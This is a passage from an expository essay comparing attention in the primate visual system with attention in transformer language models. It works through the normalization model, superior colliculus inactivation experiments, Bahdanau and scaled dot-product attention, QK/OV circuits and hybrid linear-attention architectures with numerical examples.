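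Attention multiplies the drive before the division, so it affects both the numerator and the denominator. If a neuron represents the attended stimulus, its numerator grows more than its denominator, and it fires more. If a neuron represents something else nearby, only its denominator grows, so it fires less even though its own gain is still 1. An earlier model by Geoffrey Boynton applied the gain after normalization and had to use gains below 1 to produce the same reduction.

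### An example with two stimuli

A reduced formula for one neuron with two stimuli in its receptive field shows the effect in numbers:

R = (a1·w1 + a2·w2) / (a1 + a2 + s)

Here w1 and w2 are how strongly each stimulus drives the neuron, a1 and a2 are their attentional gains, and s is a small constant that corresponds to σ. Suppose the neuron prefers the first stimulus, with w1 = 100, w2 = 20 and s = 0.1. When the animal attends to neither stimulus, both gains are 1 and R is 120 divided by 2.1, or about 57. Attending to the preferred stimulus raises a1 to 3, and R rises to 320 divided by 4.1, or about 78. Attending to the other stimulus instead raises a2 to 3 and leaves a1 at 1, and R falls to 160 divided by 4.1, or about 39.

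With a much larger gain, R would approach 100 in one case and 20 in the other, as if the unattended stimulus were absent. Normalization could therefore produce the apparent shrinking of the receptive field that Moran and Desimone described, even if the receptive field did not change.

Reynolds and Heeger assign gains to neurons, but the reduced formula assigns them to stimuli and leaves out the surrounding population. The smallest population that can be used to check the formula has two neurons, one preferring each stimulus. With both stimuli present, each neuron has a drive of 120, with 100 from its preferred stimulus and 20 from the other. This example takes the suppressive drive to be the average across the two neurons and ignores σ and the threshold. Without attention, the first neuron's response is 120/120, or 1. A gain of 3 on that neuron makes its response 360/240, or 1.5, while a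 gain of 3 on the other neuron makes it 120/240, or 0.5. These changes are in the same direction as in the reduced formula but larger, at 50% up or down compared with about 37% up and 32% down. The reduced formula is therefore useful for understanding how the mechanism works, but not for predicting the size of an effect.

### Testing the model

One disagreement the model is meant to resolve concerns contrast. In a 2000 study of 39 V4 neurons, Reynolds and his colleagues found that attention increased firing most at intermediate contrasts and only modestly at high ones. In 2006, Tori Williford and Maunsell found substantial increases even at the highest contrasts. Attention raised firing by about 80% at low contrast and about 20% at high contrast.

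The model can produce both patterns. If the stimulus is small and the attention field is wide, the gain multiplies the drive and the suppression almost equally. Without attention, a neuron's response to contrast c is proportional to c/(c + σ). Attention changes this to c/(c + σ/γ), where γ is the attentional gain, which has the same effect as multiplying the contrast by γ. If σ is 10% contrast and γ is 2, attention raises the response to a 10% stimulus from 50% to 67% of the maximum, but the response to a full-contrast stimulus only from 91% to 95%.

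If the stimulus is large and the attention field is narrow, much of the suppression comes from surrounding neurons that attention has not boosted. The response at high contrast is then roughly γ/(γ + β), where β is the strength of that suppression. With β at 0.5, attention that raises γ from 1 to 2 increases the response from 67% to 80%, even at contrasts where the response would otherwise have levelled off. Williford and Maunsell did use larger stimuli, relative to the receptive fields, than Reynolds's team had.

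The same reasoning applies to tuning curves. An attention field that covers one place and all orientations scales the whole curve by the same factor, as McAdams and Maunsell found. An attention field that favours one feature can narrow the curve, as other experiments have found.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because neither contrast experiment measured how widely the monkeys spread their attention. Reynolds and Heeger chose parameters that made the simulations resemble the data and did not fit them formally. They did make a testable prediction that changing the stimulus size and the spread of attention should shift the effect from one pattern to the other. *Attention and normalization circuits in macaque V1* (2015) credits normalization models with notable success in explaining how attention and contrast interact.

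Other models remain possible. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, also used normalization alone to explain the effects of attention, including why they are stronger when several stimuli share a receptive field. But *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* (2023) notes that several studies in monkeys could explain responses to multiple stimuli with a plain weighted average. Lindsay adds that models based on acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts the activity of neurons, can also reproduce the effects of attention. Reynolds and Heeger presented their model as a mathematical description and left open which circuits carry it out. A good fit to firing rates would therefore not identify the circuit, and it would not show that the changes in firing improve behaviour.

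### Silencing the superior colliculus

The most direct challenge to the idea that they do comes from the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. It helps control eye movements and contains a map of space, with each side representing the opposite side of the scene. Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon (2013), in *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention*, review evidence that it also contributes to covert attention. As with the frontal eye fields, stimulating it with currents too weak to move the eyes improved monkeys' judgements of moving dots, but only when the dots appeared in the part of the scene that the stimulated site represented.

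An older result links the colliculus to spatial neglect. Cats ignore things on one side after damage to the visual or parietal cortex of the opposite hemisphere. James Sprague reported in 1966 that damaging the colliculus on the side opposite the cortical damage could restore their responses. The review also describes a person whose neglect from frontal damage improved after later damage to the opposite colliculus. If neglect were simply the loss of the cortical tissue that represents one side of space, a second injury would be unlikely to help.

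In 2010, Lee Lovejoy and Richard Krauzlis tested whether attention needs the colliculus. Monkeys had to report the direction of motion in a cued patch of dots while ignoring a second patch, the foil. The researchers then used the drug muscimol to temporarily silence part of the colliculus. When the cued patch lay in the part of the scene represented by the silenced region, the monkeys often reported the direction of the foil instead. When a single patch appeared there without a foil, they judged its direction with only a minor loss of accuracy. The drug therefore left them able to see motion but much less able to base a choice on the cued patch.

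If the colliculus supports attention by increasing responses in visual cortex, silencing it should remove or weaken those increases. Zénon and Krauzlis (2012), in *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, tested this by recording from the middle temporal area (MT) and the medial superior temporal area (MST) before and during inactivation of the colliculus. These areas of visual cortex process motion, and attention is known to change their responses.

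A monkey looked at the centre of the screen while a coloured cue marked one of two locations. Patches of moving dots then appeared at both. About 0.8 to 4.3 seconds later, one patch changed direction. The monkey had to press a button if the cued patch changed and do nothing if the other patch, the foil, changed. Researchers could therefore record the same neuron with identical dots in its receptive field, both when that patch was cued and when it was the foil.

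Inactivating the colliculus made the monkeys much worse at detecting changes in the cued patch when it lay in the affected region. They pressed the button normally when the cued patch lay elsewhere, which rules out a general difficulty with pressing it. Yet the neurons in MT and MST still responded to the cue as before. Krauzlis and colleagues report that each major signature of attention remained, and that overall firing rates and the neurons' ability to detect the change in motion stayed the same.

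The experiment shows that the attentional changes in MT and MST are not sufficient for attentive behaviour, at least in this task. They may still be necessary, since the monkeys might have done even worse without them. The colliculus may be where attention happens, but it could instead be needed for a later step, in which the brain uses the signals from visual cortex to choose a response.

### Where the colliculus acts

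Krauzlis and colleagues considered several routes by which the colliculus could affect such a step. It sends signals to the frontal eye fields through the thalamus, but they argued that a disturbance in the frontal eye fields should also have affected visual cortex, since stimulating them affects V4. They found a route through the basal ganglia more plausible. These structures deep in the brain help to select actions, and could choose between sensory signals without changing the signals themselves. The colliculus represents locations but not colours or shapes, so it might act as an index of which location's signals other areas should use.

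Krauzlis later took this idea further, proposing that attention is an effect of selection and not its cause. Guarino (2018), in *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, defends that view by comparing it with Daniel Dennett's philosophy of mind, in which competing processes can produce a selection without an inner observer to direct them. Krauzlis's view would answer the complaint of Hommel and colleagues that psychologists explain selection by appealing to attention, but researchers would still need to explain how the selection happens.

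Later recordings support a role for the basal ganglia. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* (2020) found that the effects of attention on neurons in the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia, do depend on the colliculus. A reviewer objected that the monkeys' behaviour had also changed. If an animal no longer attends to one side, neurons that normally reflect its attention will change whether or not they depend directly on the colliculus.

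That objection applies to any experiment in which both behaviour and neural activity change, so it is especially informative that neurons in MT and MST kept their modulation even though the animals did much worse at the task. Drugs also act long enough that the rest of the brain could adapt. Katz, Bohlen and colleagues (2025) used light to control neurons for brief periods and still produced deficits in covert attention that were specific to one place and separate from sensory and motor problems.

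The colliculus does affect attention-related activity in some parts of the cortex. Katz and Krauzlis found that inactivating the colliculus lowered monkeys' hit rates and weakened the effects of attention in the frontal eye fields. The colliculus also affects a small region on the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe. In earlier brain scans, this region lost the most attention-related activity when the colliculus was inactive, and silencing the region itself produced similar attention deficits.

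These findings weaken the argument that the frontal eye fields could not be involved because visual cortex was unaffected. The results could be reconciled if the modulation that remained in the frontal eye fields was enough to maintain the effects in MT and MST, or if those effects came from somewhere else. The difference in tasks may also help explain the results. Zénon and Krauzlis compared trials with the cue on one patch or the other, while Katz and Krauzlis compared blocks in which monkeys attended to both patches with blocks in which they ignored both and watched the central point.

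In *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS*, Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) used the second kind of task to study brain rhythms. They measured local field potentials, voltage changes that combine the activity of many cells near an electrode. Inactivating the colliculus roughly halved attention's effect on these signals in the frontal eye fields. In the temporal region, that effect stayed largely intact, even though attention's effect on spiking there changed markedly and the monkeys performed worse. Field potentials measure synchrony only indirectly, but the result is a reason to doubt that rhythms and firing rates reflect a single attentional mechanism.

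## How attention works in a transformer

Attention was introduced into language models to solve a problem in machine translation. By 2014, researchers were building translation systems out of two recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and, after each word, updates a vector called the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. One network, the encoder, read the source sentence and passed a single vector to the other, the decoder, which wrote the translation from it. The vector was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer.

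### Soft alignment in translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck by keeping one vector for every source word. Their encoder reads the sentence both forwards and backwards, and joins the two hidden states at word j into a vector h_j. Before the decoder produces word i of the translation, the model computes a score for each source word:

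e_ij = v · tanh(W s_(i−1) + U h_j)

Here s_(i−1) is the decoder's hidden state just before it produces the word. The matrices W and U and the vector v contain numbers that the model learns in training, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. This method is known as additive attention, because the model adds the two transformed vectors together on the way to the score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

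α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The weighted average of the source vectors is the context vector:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

The decoder chooses the next word using the context vector, its own hidden state and the word it has just produced. It gets a new context vector for every word it produces, so no single vector has to hold the whole sentence. The model learns the scores from the same training that improves its translations, without labels showing which French word corresponds to which English one.

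Bahdanau and his co-authors tested the model by having it translate 3,003 English sentences into French. It scored 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a similar network without attention scored 17.8. Its scores did not drop even on sentences of 50 words or more. The network without attention tended to stray from the meaning of long sentences. In one example, it turned a phrase about a doctor's "status as a health care worker" into French for "his state of health". Moses, an established system that translated phrase by phrase, scored higher overall, at 33.3. But on sentences without words outside the neural model's vocabulary, a version of the attention model that had trained for longer scored slightly higher than Moses, at 36.2 to 35.6.

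### The alignment plots

The same paper showed the weights as grids, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. Most of the bright squares lay on the diagonal, because the two languages mostly put words in the same order. They left the diagonal where the order differs. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights paired "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic", and "européenne" with "European". When it wrote the "l'" of "l'homme", it gave weight to both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows.

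People read these grids as explanations partly because the weights in each row sum to one, so they look like shares of responsibility, and because they match the lines a bilingual person might draw between the sentences. The weights are also part of the computation that produced the translation, whereas many explanations of neural networks come from a separate analysis afterwards. Bahdanau and colleagues encouraged this reading by writing that the plots show which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word.

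However, the plots don't establish that much. The vector for "the" contains information about "man", because half of it comes from a network that read the sentence backwards. The model could therefore have chosen "l'" without giving any weight to "man". The decoder's hidden state also affects the choice of word, and the plots don't show it.

### Queries, keys and values

Recurrent networks also had the drawback of processing words in order. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so a computer can't work on all the words of a training sentence at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence with attention. The paper's larger model beat the best published results for translating English into German by more than two BLEU points, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors.

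The main new component is self-attention, in which tokens attend to other tokens in the same sequence. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents what a position is looking for, the key what it offers for matching, and the value what it passes on. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of their length, d_k. To compute a dot product, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Softmax turns the scores into weights, as in the translation model, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one formula covers the whole sequence:

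Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose a sequence has three tokens, queries and keys have four entries each, and the last token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of 4, which is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
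| Second | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| Third | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The three exponentials add up to 11.107, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1), which comes to (0.755, 0.335).

A token's weight depends on the other tokens' keys as well as on how well its own key matches the query. If a fourth token had the same key as the first, the first token's weight would fall from 0.665 to about 0.40, even though its own key and the query were unchanged. The weights must sum to one even when no key matches the query well. In that case, much of the total often goes to an attention sink, such as the first token, whose content hardly matters.

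The division by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The effect is much larger with realistic vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d_k. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of length 64, so the dot product would have a standard deviation of 8. A difference of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. At such extremes, small changes in the scores barely alter the weights, so the gradients used in training become very small. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why additive attention had outperformed unscaled dot products on long vectors. They preferred dot products because computers can calculate them quickly as matrix multiplications.

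### Masks, word order and cross-attention

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position in a text at once. If a position could attend to later tokens, it could copy the token it is supposed to predict. A causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. If the query in the example belonged to the second token, the mask would remove the third, and the other two weights would become 0.731 and 0.269.

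The attention formula also does not depend on word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens would leave each one's key and value unchanged, so the weighted sum would be the same. The original transformer therefore adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Its entries are sines and cosines of the position at many wavelengths. For any fixed distance, a single matrix can turn the vector for any position into the vector for the position that far away, which should make it easier to learn a rule such as "attend to the previous word". Learned position vectors worked almost equally well. Many newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the scores reflect the distance between tokens.

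The translation model of 2017 still had an encoder and a decoder, and it used attention in three places. Tokens attended to each other within the encoder, without a mask, and within the decoder, with a mask. The decoder also used cross-attention, in which the queries came from the translation so far and the keys and values came from the encoder. Cross-attention does the same job as the earlier alignment model, so its weights are the closest equivalent of the alignment plots. Most current language models have only a decoder and process the prompt and the answer as one sequence.

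### Heads and the residual stream

A single set of attention weights produces one average, which would mix together information from, for example, the subject of a token's sentence and the word just before the token. The transformer therefore runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices for queries, keys and values. The standard model in the 2017 paper had token vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads that each worked with vectors of 64. Because the heads are small, together they take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

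A transformer has many attention maps rather than one. The original model used attention in three ways, each with six layers of eight heads, so it produced 144 maps for every sentence. Vaswani and colleagues printed a few of them and wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", since many heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. They presented this as a side benefit and did not test it.

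The model adds the output of the heads to each token's existing vector. A small network, often called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately, and the model adds its output too. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added. Later layers can therefore use what earlier layers have added.

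A token's own information therefore moves up through the layers whatever the attention weights are, even when a head gives that token's own position a weight of zero. Information from other tokens can arrive only through attention, because the MLP never combines positions. In a standard transformer, the complete set of attention maps shows every route by which one token could have influenced another, but not what information travelled along it.

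### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Elhage and her co-authors separated the routes from what travels along them. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the output of one head at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention weight A_ij determines how much position i takes from position j. W_V produces the values, and W_O writes the result back into the residual stream. The attention weights depend on the query and key matrices but not on W_V or W_O, so a head has two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. An attention map shows the result of the QK circuit and contains no information about the OV circuit.

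"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives an example from a transformer with a single layer of attention and no MLPs. A head can learn that "keep" followed later by "in" often leads to "mind", and that "keep" followed later by "at" often leads to "bay". To make both predictions, the head attends back to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and its OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit can't match each ending to the right preposition, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, which is a small but systematic error. The attention map looks sensible in every case because the fault is in the OV circuit.

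Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which someone runs a model once, records all of its attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, so each score is an exact sum of the individual tokens' contributions. In a one-layer model they examined, 10 of 12 heads mainly copied by one measure, meaning that they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to.

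"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives exact results only for models with at most two layers and no MLPs. MLPs are not linear, so freezing the attention weights of a full-sized model does not make its output a simple sum. The paper names this as a major weakness. Attention heads in large models can still be divided into QK and OV circuits, but these circuits account for a smaller part of what the models do.

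Attention maps are harder to interpret when a transformer has even two layers. A head in the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that heads in the first layer have already changed. If a first-layer head copies information from "Anna" to the position of "because", a second-layer head that attends to "because" may pick up information about Anna. Its map would correctly show a large weight on that position, but a reader could wrongly infer that the head was using the word "because" itself. Elhage and colleagues found that such chains of copying contributed little in their small two-layer models. More often, the first layer mattered by changing where the second layer attended.

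### Attention in the models of 2025 and 2026

The main drawback of the 2017 design is the amount of computation and memory it needs for long texts. With a causal mask, a head compares about half a million pairs of tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about five billion in a text of 100,000. While it writes, the model also stores the keys and values of all the tokens so far in the KV cache, which grows with every token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers have reduced these demands, and lists the designs of 59 model releases up to September 2026. It reports that designs have become more varied over time. Some companies do not publish the details of their models, so this finding is based mainly on those that do.

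The mildest changes shrink the cache and leave the attention weights as they were. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. A layer with 32 heads in groups of four stores 8 sets of keys and values instead of 32, but still produces 32 attention maps. Other models store a compressed vector for each token and expand it when needed. Kimi-VL, for example, keeps one vector of 576 numbers per token in each such layer (*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, 2026).

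Other designs limit which tokens a query can reach. In a sliding window, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Information from further back can arrive only if tokens in between pass it on from layer to layer. With a window of 1,000 tokens, information from 1,500 tokens back needs at least two layers to arrive, and no attention map will show a direct connection. Sparse attention chooses tokens by their content. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small separate component called an indexer selects the blocks of text that the main attention then processes. A weight of zero in such a model may mean only that the indexer left the token out, and the attention map doesn't show why.

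Linear attention is a bigger departure, because it does away with the softmax and the growing cache. The layer keeps a matrix H of fixed size and updates it at every token. Tan and colleagues give the version used in Mamba-2, a state-space model, which comes from a different line of research but works in much the same way:

H_t = a_t H_(t−1) + b_t u_tᵀ

r_t = H_tᵀ c_t

Here u_t is the content to be stored, b_t acts as a key and c_t as a query. The number a_t is a gate that sets how much of the old matrix is kept at that step. The layer's output at that token is based on r_t. Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen3.5 models use, also has a gate, and it corrects what the matrix already holds for a key before storing something new under it.

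This computation has no attention weights, but similar numbers can be calculated. In the output at the fourth token, the second token's content is multiplied by (c_4 · b_2) × a_3 × a_4. If the match c_4 · b_2 is 1 and both gates are 0.5, the multiplier is 0.25. These multipliers can be negative and need not sum to one, so they can't be read as a division of attention among tokens. The model also never stores them separately, because H mixes together the content of all the tokens so far.

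The fixed-size matrix in linear attention brings back the bottleneck that attention was introduced to remove, and models that use only linear attention are worse at retrieving exact details from earlier in a text. Many developers therefore build hybrids, which keep full (softmax) attention in a minority of layers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) fixes the number of layers that keep full attention and uses linear attention in the rest. Jamba has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Qwen3.5 has one for every three linear-attention layers, and two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models have four full-attention layers out of 40.

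### What attention maps leave out in hybrid models

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested whether the softmax layers of a hybrid model do the retrieving while the linear layers supply general background. They gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the first softmax layer that could retrieve the answer was layer 19, which they call the reader. At the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, the reader put 0.83 of its attention weight on the correct pair.

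They then took two prompts with the same list but different questions. At the last position of one prompt, they replaced the output of the three linear layers just before the reader with the output from the other prompt. In 99% of cases, the model answered the other prompt's question. The reader's attention also moved to the other pair, although the prompt's list and question had not changed. Swapping the output of any other group of linear layers had no effect.

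When the researchers computed the reader's query without those three layers, it picked the correct pair only about half the time, but when they computed the keys without them, it still picked the correct pair every time. The layers therefore determine which pair the reader's query matches. Copying only the three layers' stored matrices from one prompt to the other also redirected the answer in 99% of cases, while copying the input these layers received at the last position did not redirect it. So information about which key the question named had not yet reached the last position in a usable form, and it got there through the linear layers' stored matrices, which have no attention map.

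In a standard transformer, earlier heads also help build a later head's query, but their maps at least show where the information came from. In this hybrid, the reader's map correctly shows which pair the model looked up, but no softmax map shows how the word "mango" in the question led the model to that pair.

The reader's attention map did not reliably indicate the model's answer either. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the three linear layers, the reader's attention to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers compensated. In the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, later layers did not compensate, and accuracy fell to 13%. These results come from short artificial lists, and the arrangement changes with model size. In the 27-billion-parameter model, five groups of linear layers together directed the readers, and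 the model still answered every question correctly after the researchers removed all five.

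## The two mechanisms compared

The formulas for attention in the brain and in a transformer are more alike than the systems they describe. Two small changes turn the reduced normalization formula for a neuron with several stimuli in its receptive field into the weighted average that an attention head computes. The systems differ more in where the control signal comes from, what limits attention and what can interrupt it.

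### From normalization to softmax

For any number of stimuli, the reduced formula is

R = Σ_j a_j w_j / (Σ_j a_j + s)

As before, w_j is the drive from stimulus j, a_j is its attentional gain, and s is the small constant. Every gain is positive, so it equals the exponential of some number e_j. Replacing a_j with exp(e_j) and setting s to zero gives

R = Σ_j α_j w_j, where α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

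The α_j are softmax weights, the e_j are attention scores, and w_j takes the place of a value. Adding to a score in a transformer is therefore equivalent to multiplying a gain in the brain. A stimulus with a gain of 3 has a score about 1.1 higher than one with a gain of 1, because the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1.

R is a single neuron's response, whereas a transformer's values are vectors, but the responses of a group of neurons also form a vector. Suppose one neuron responds at 100 to the first stimulus and 20 to the second, and another neuron does the reverse. If the animal attends to the first stimulus with a gain of 3 and s is zero, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the neurons respond at 80 and 40. An attention head with the same weights and the values (100, 20) and (20, 100) would also output (80, 40).

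This derivation works for the reduced formula but only loosely for the full model. There, the denominator depends on the drives as well as the gains, so a stronger stimulus suppresses its neighbours more even when its gain is 1. In a transformer, the size of a value has no effect on the weights. In visual cortex, the average appears as a changed response in neurons that already represented the stimuli, whereas an attention head adds its average to the vector of another token, which may be thousands of words away.

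### What the constant does

Setting s to zero makes the weights sum to one. With a positive s, they sum to Σa / (Σa + s), which is always less than one. In the three-token example from the previous section, the scores were 2, 1 and 0, and their exponentials added up to 11.107, so the weights would sum to 0.92 if s were 1.

If all three scores fall by 5, as if none of the keys matched the query well, the softmax weights stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With the constant, the weights sum to just 0.07 and the output nearly vanishes. A neuron that follows the normalization formula can therefore respond weakly when all its inputs are weak, while an attention head always has to distribute its full weight.

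The constant has the same effect as an extra token with a score of ln s and a value of zero, which takes a share of the weight and adds nothing to the output. A transformer can learn to use an existing token in roughly this way, and attention sinks may be an example. So the neuron and the transformer differ more in design than in ability, since the neuron has the constant built in and the transformer has to learn a substitute.

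### Goals and salience in the attention score

The distinction between endogenous and exogenous attention also has a possible counterpart in the formula. Let q̄ be a head's average query over some set of positions, and write the query at position i as q̄ + δ_i, where δ_i is its deviation from the average. The attention score then splits into two parts:

e_ij = q̄ · k_j / √d_k + δ_i · k_j / √d_k

The first part depends only on token j and, because the deviations average to zero, equals the token's average score. It gives the token the same advantage or disadvantage with every query, much as a bright flash draws attention whatever a person is looking for. The second part depends on how well the token matches the particular query at position i, which is closer to searching for a friend's red hat. Softmax takes the exponential of the sum, so the two parts act as gains that multiply each other.

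Suppose a head has two queries, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and three tokens with keys (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and its scores aren't scaled. The average query is (1, 0), so the first token gets 2 from the key alone and the others get 0. For the query (1, 1), the match adds 1 to the second token's score and subtracts 1 from the third's. For (1, −1), it does the opposite. The first token gets a weight of 0.705 for both queries. The second and third get 0.259 and 0.035 for (1, 1), and these two weights are swapped for (1, −1).

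This split is possible for any head, so it can't show that a head contains two mechanisms. It also depends on which queries go into the average. If three-quarters of the queries were (1, 1), the average would be (1, 0.5), and the second token would gain 0.5 from its key alone, although the token itself hadn't changed. A token can therefore look salient because its key matches the head's average query, which resembles the effect of selection history more than that of a flash.

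Physical salience depends on the surroundings, since a red square stands out among green squares but not among red ones. In a transformer's first layer, a token's key reflects only the token and perhaps its position, so the key-only part of its score does not depend on neighbouring tokens. Later layers can compute keys that reflect context. Timing is a bigger problem for the parallel, because exogenous attention is soon followed by inhibition of return, while the key-only part of a score has no such time course. It applies equally to every later query, except in models that rotate queries and keys by position, where it varies with distance but not with whether a head has already attended to the token.

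Lindsay doubts that self-attention resembles attention in the brain. In her view, it has no obvious top-down component driven by what the decoder needs, and under some conditions it amounts to a convolution, a standard filtering step in image processing. She suggests priming as the closest counterpart in psychology. In priming, an earlier word changes how people process a later one, so they may recognise "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school".

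That objection applies to the 2017 translation model, whose encoder processed the whole source sentence before the decoder produced anything. It is weaker for decoder-only models, where the instructions are part of the same sequence and can shape later queries. When Zeng and colleagues transferred information about a different question into a prompt, the reader's attention moved to a different pair. Goals can therefore direct a transformer's attention, but the model receives them as additional text and processes them with the same operations as the text it is searching.

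### Operation by operation

The table compares the brain's attention with standard softmax self-attention in a model that has only a decoder.

| | Brain | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the control signal | Frontal and parietal areas and structures below the cortex, influenced by goals, events and past rewards | Queries and keys that each head computes from the tokens themselves |
| What is selected | Places, features and objects | The values of tokens |
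| Competition | Neurons reduce each other's responses through shared normalization | Tokens compete for shares of a fixed total |
| Capacity limit | Better processing in one place usually means worse processing elsewhere | Weights sum to one, separately for every query and head |
| Timing | About 120 ms for exogenous attention to peak and 300 ms to deploy endogenous attention | One calculation per layer, repeated for each new token |
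| Feedback | Later areas change activity in earlier ones while the stimulus is present | None within a single pass; outputs affect later layers and later tokens |
| Suppression | Weaker responses to unattended stimuli; slower responses at recently checked places | Weights close to zero, with no lasting effect on the next query |
| Unexpected events | The dorsal network reorients, and the ventral network responds if the event is relevant | The same steps as for any other token |

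The two mechanisms are most alike in competition, where the normalization formula applies, and least alike in control. A transformer has no counterpart of the frontal eye fields, and no other separate network that sends attention signals to the rest. Each head computes its own weights. Lindsay considers one version of this difference superficial. Experimenters cue people in order to know where their attention should be, but outside the laboratory people constantly decide for themselves what to attend to, and many artificial systems also generate their own signals from the input. Even so, the brain's attention signals come from identifiable regions that researchers can silence while leaving much of vision intact, whereas a transformer computes both the weights and the content they act on from the same vectors.

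Lindsay finds better matches among older image-processing networks. Some select one patch of an image at a time to process in detail, which resembles moving the eyes. Others multiply all the activity at one location by the same factor, which resembles covert spatial attention. Self-attention is more like the sideways connections within a single visual area.

As for the capacity row, attention weights must sum to one only within a single query in a single head. A layer with 32 heads could give a weight of 0.99 to 32 different tokens at once, and each head has a full unit of weight to distribute again at the next position. A standard head also does the same amount of computation for a token whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.001. Lindsay defines attention as flexible control of limited computational resources, and the transformer mechanism hardly fits that definition.

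But she identifies a different limit. The context vector in the early translation models was a bottleneck because its length was fixed, though its contents changed with every word. An attention head's output also has a fixed length, and averaging many values loses detail. This limits how much information the head can pass on, but not how many tokens the model can process. Sparse attention is closer to biological attention because leaving out blocks of text saves a limited resource.

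Suppression in the brain can outlast the moment of selection. In negative priming, people respond more slowly or less accurately when the current target was a distractor on the previous trial. Softmax has no equivalent, because a weight near zero for one query doesn't affect the token's score for the next query. Softmax weights are also never negative, so if attending to a token is to make a prediction less likely, the head's OV circuit has to produce that effect.

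An unexpected word changes what a model computes, and later heads may give it a lot of weight. But the word passes through the same number of layers as any other, and nothing interrupts the computation and redirects it.

### The missing loop

Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, argues that neuroscience can learn from transformers. Researchers often study how attention signals change activity in sensory areas separately from how higher areas generate those signals. The normalization model, for example, takes the attention field as given and calculates its effects. In a transformer, the same training shapes both the attention weights and how later layers use the results. Gros argues that this joint training is necessary because parts of a network that train separately develop their own internal codes and can't communicate. He concludes that a full theory of attention has to include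 the loop between generating the signals and processing them.

The complaint is fair, but separating the two has been useful. Moore and Armstrong could show that frontal activity affects V4 because they supplied the signal themselves instead of waiting for the monkey's brain to generate it. The loop in a transformer is also mainly a feature of training. During a single pass, a head computes its attention weights before it produces an output, and the output can't change them.

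Gros also interprets bottom-up attention as a restricted form of self-attention, since the sideways comparisons that detect salient features change only slowly in adults. This would explain why an odd item stands out without instructions. His article is a perspective and does not test the idea experimentally.

### Could the cortex compute self-attention?

Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, propose a circuit in which each cortical area acts as one attention head. It uses pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and the thalamus, which exchanges signals with every cortical area. Pyramidal cells near the cortical surface receive a query on their lower branches and a key on their upper ones, and multiply the two. They send the result to deeper pyramidal cells, which multiply it by a value. Another group of deep cells adds up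 these products and sends the sum to the thalamus, where it joins the output of other cortical areas.

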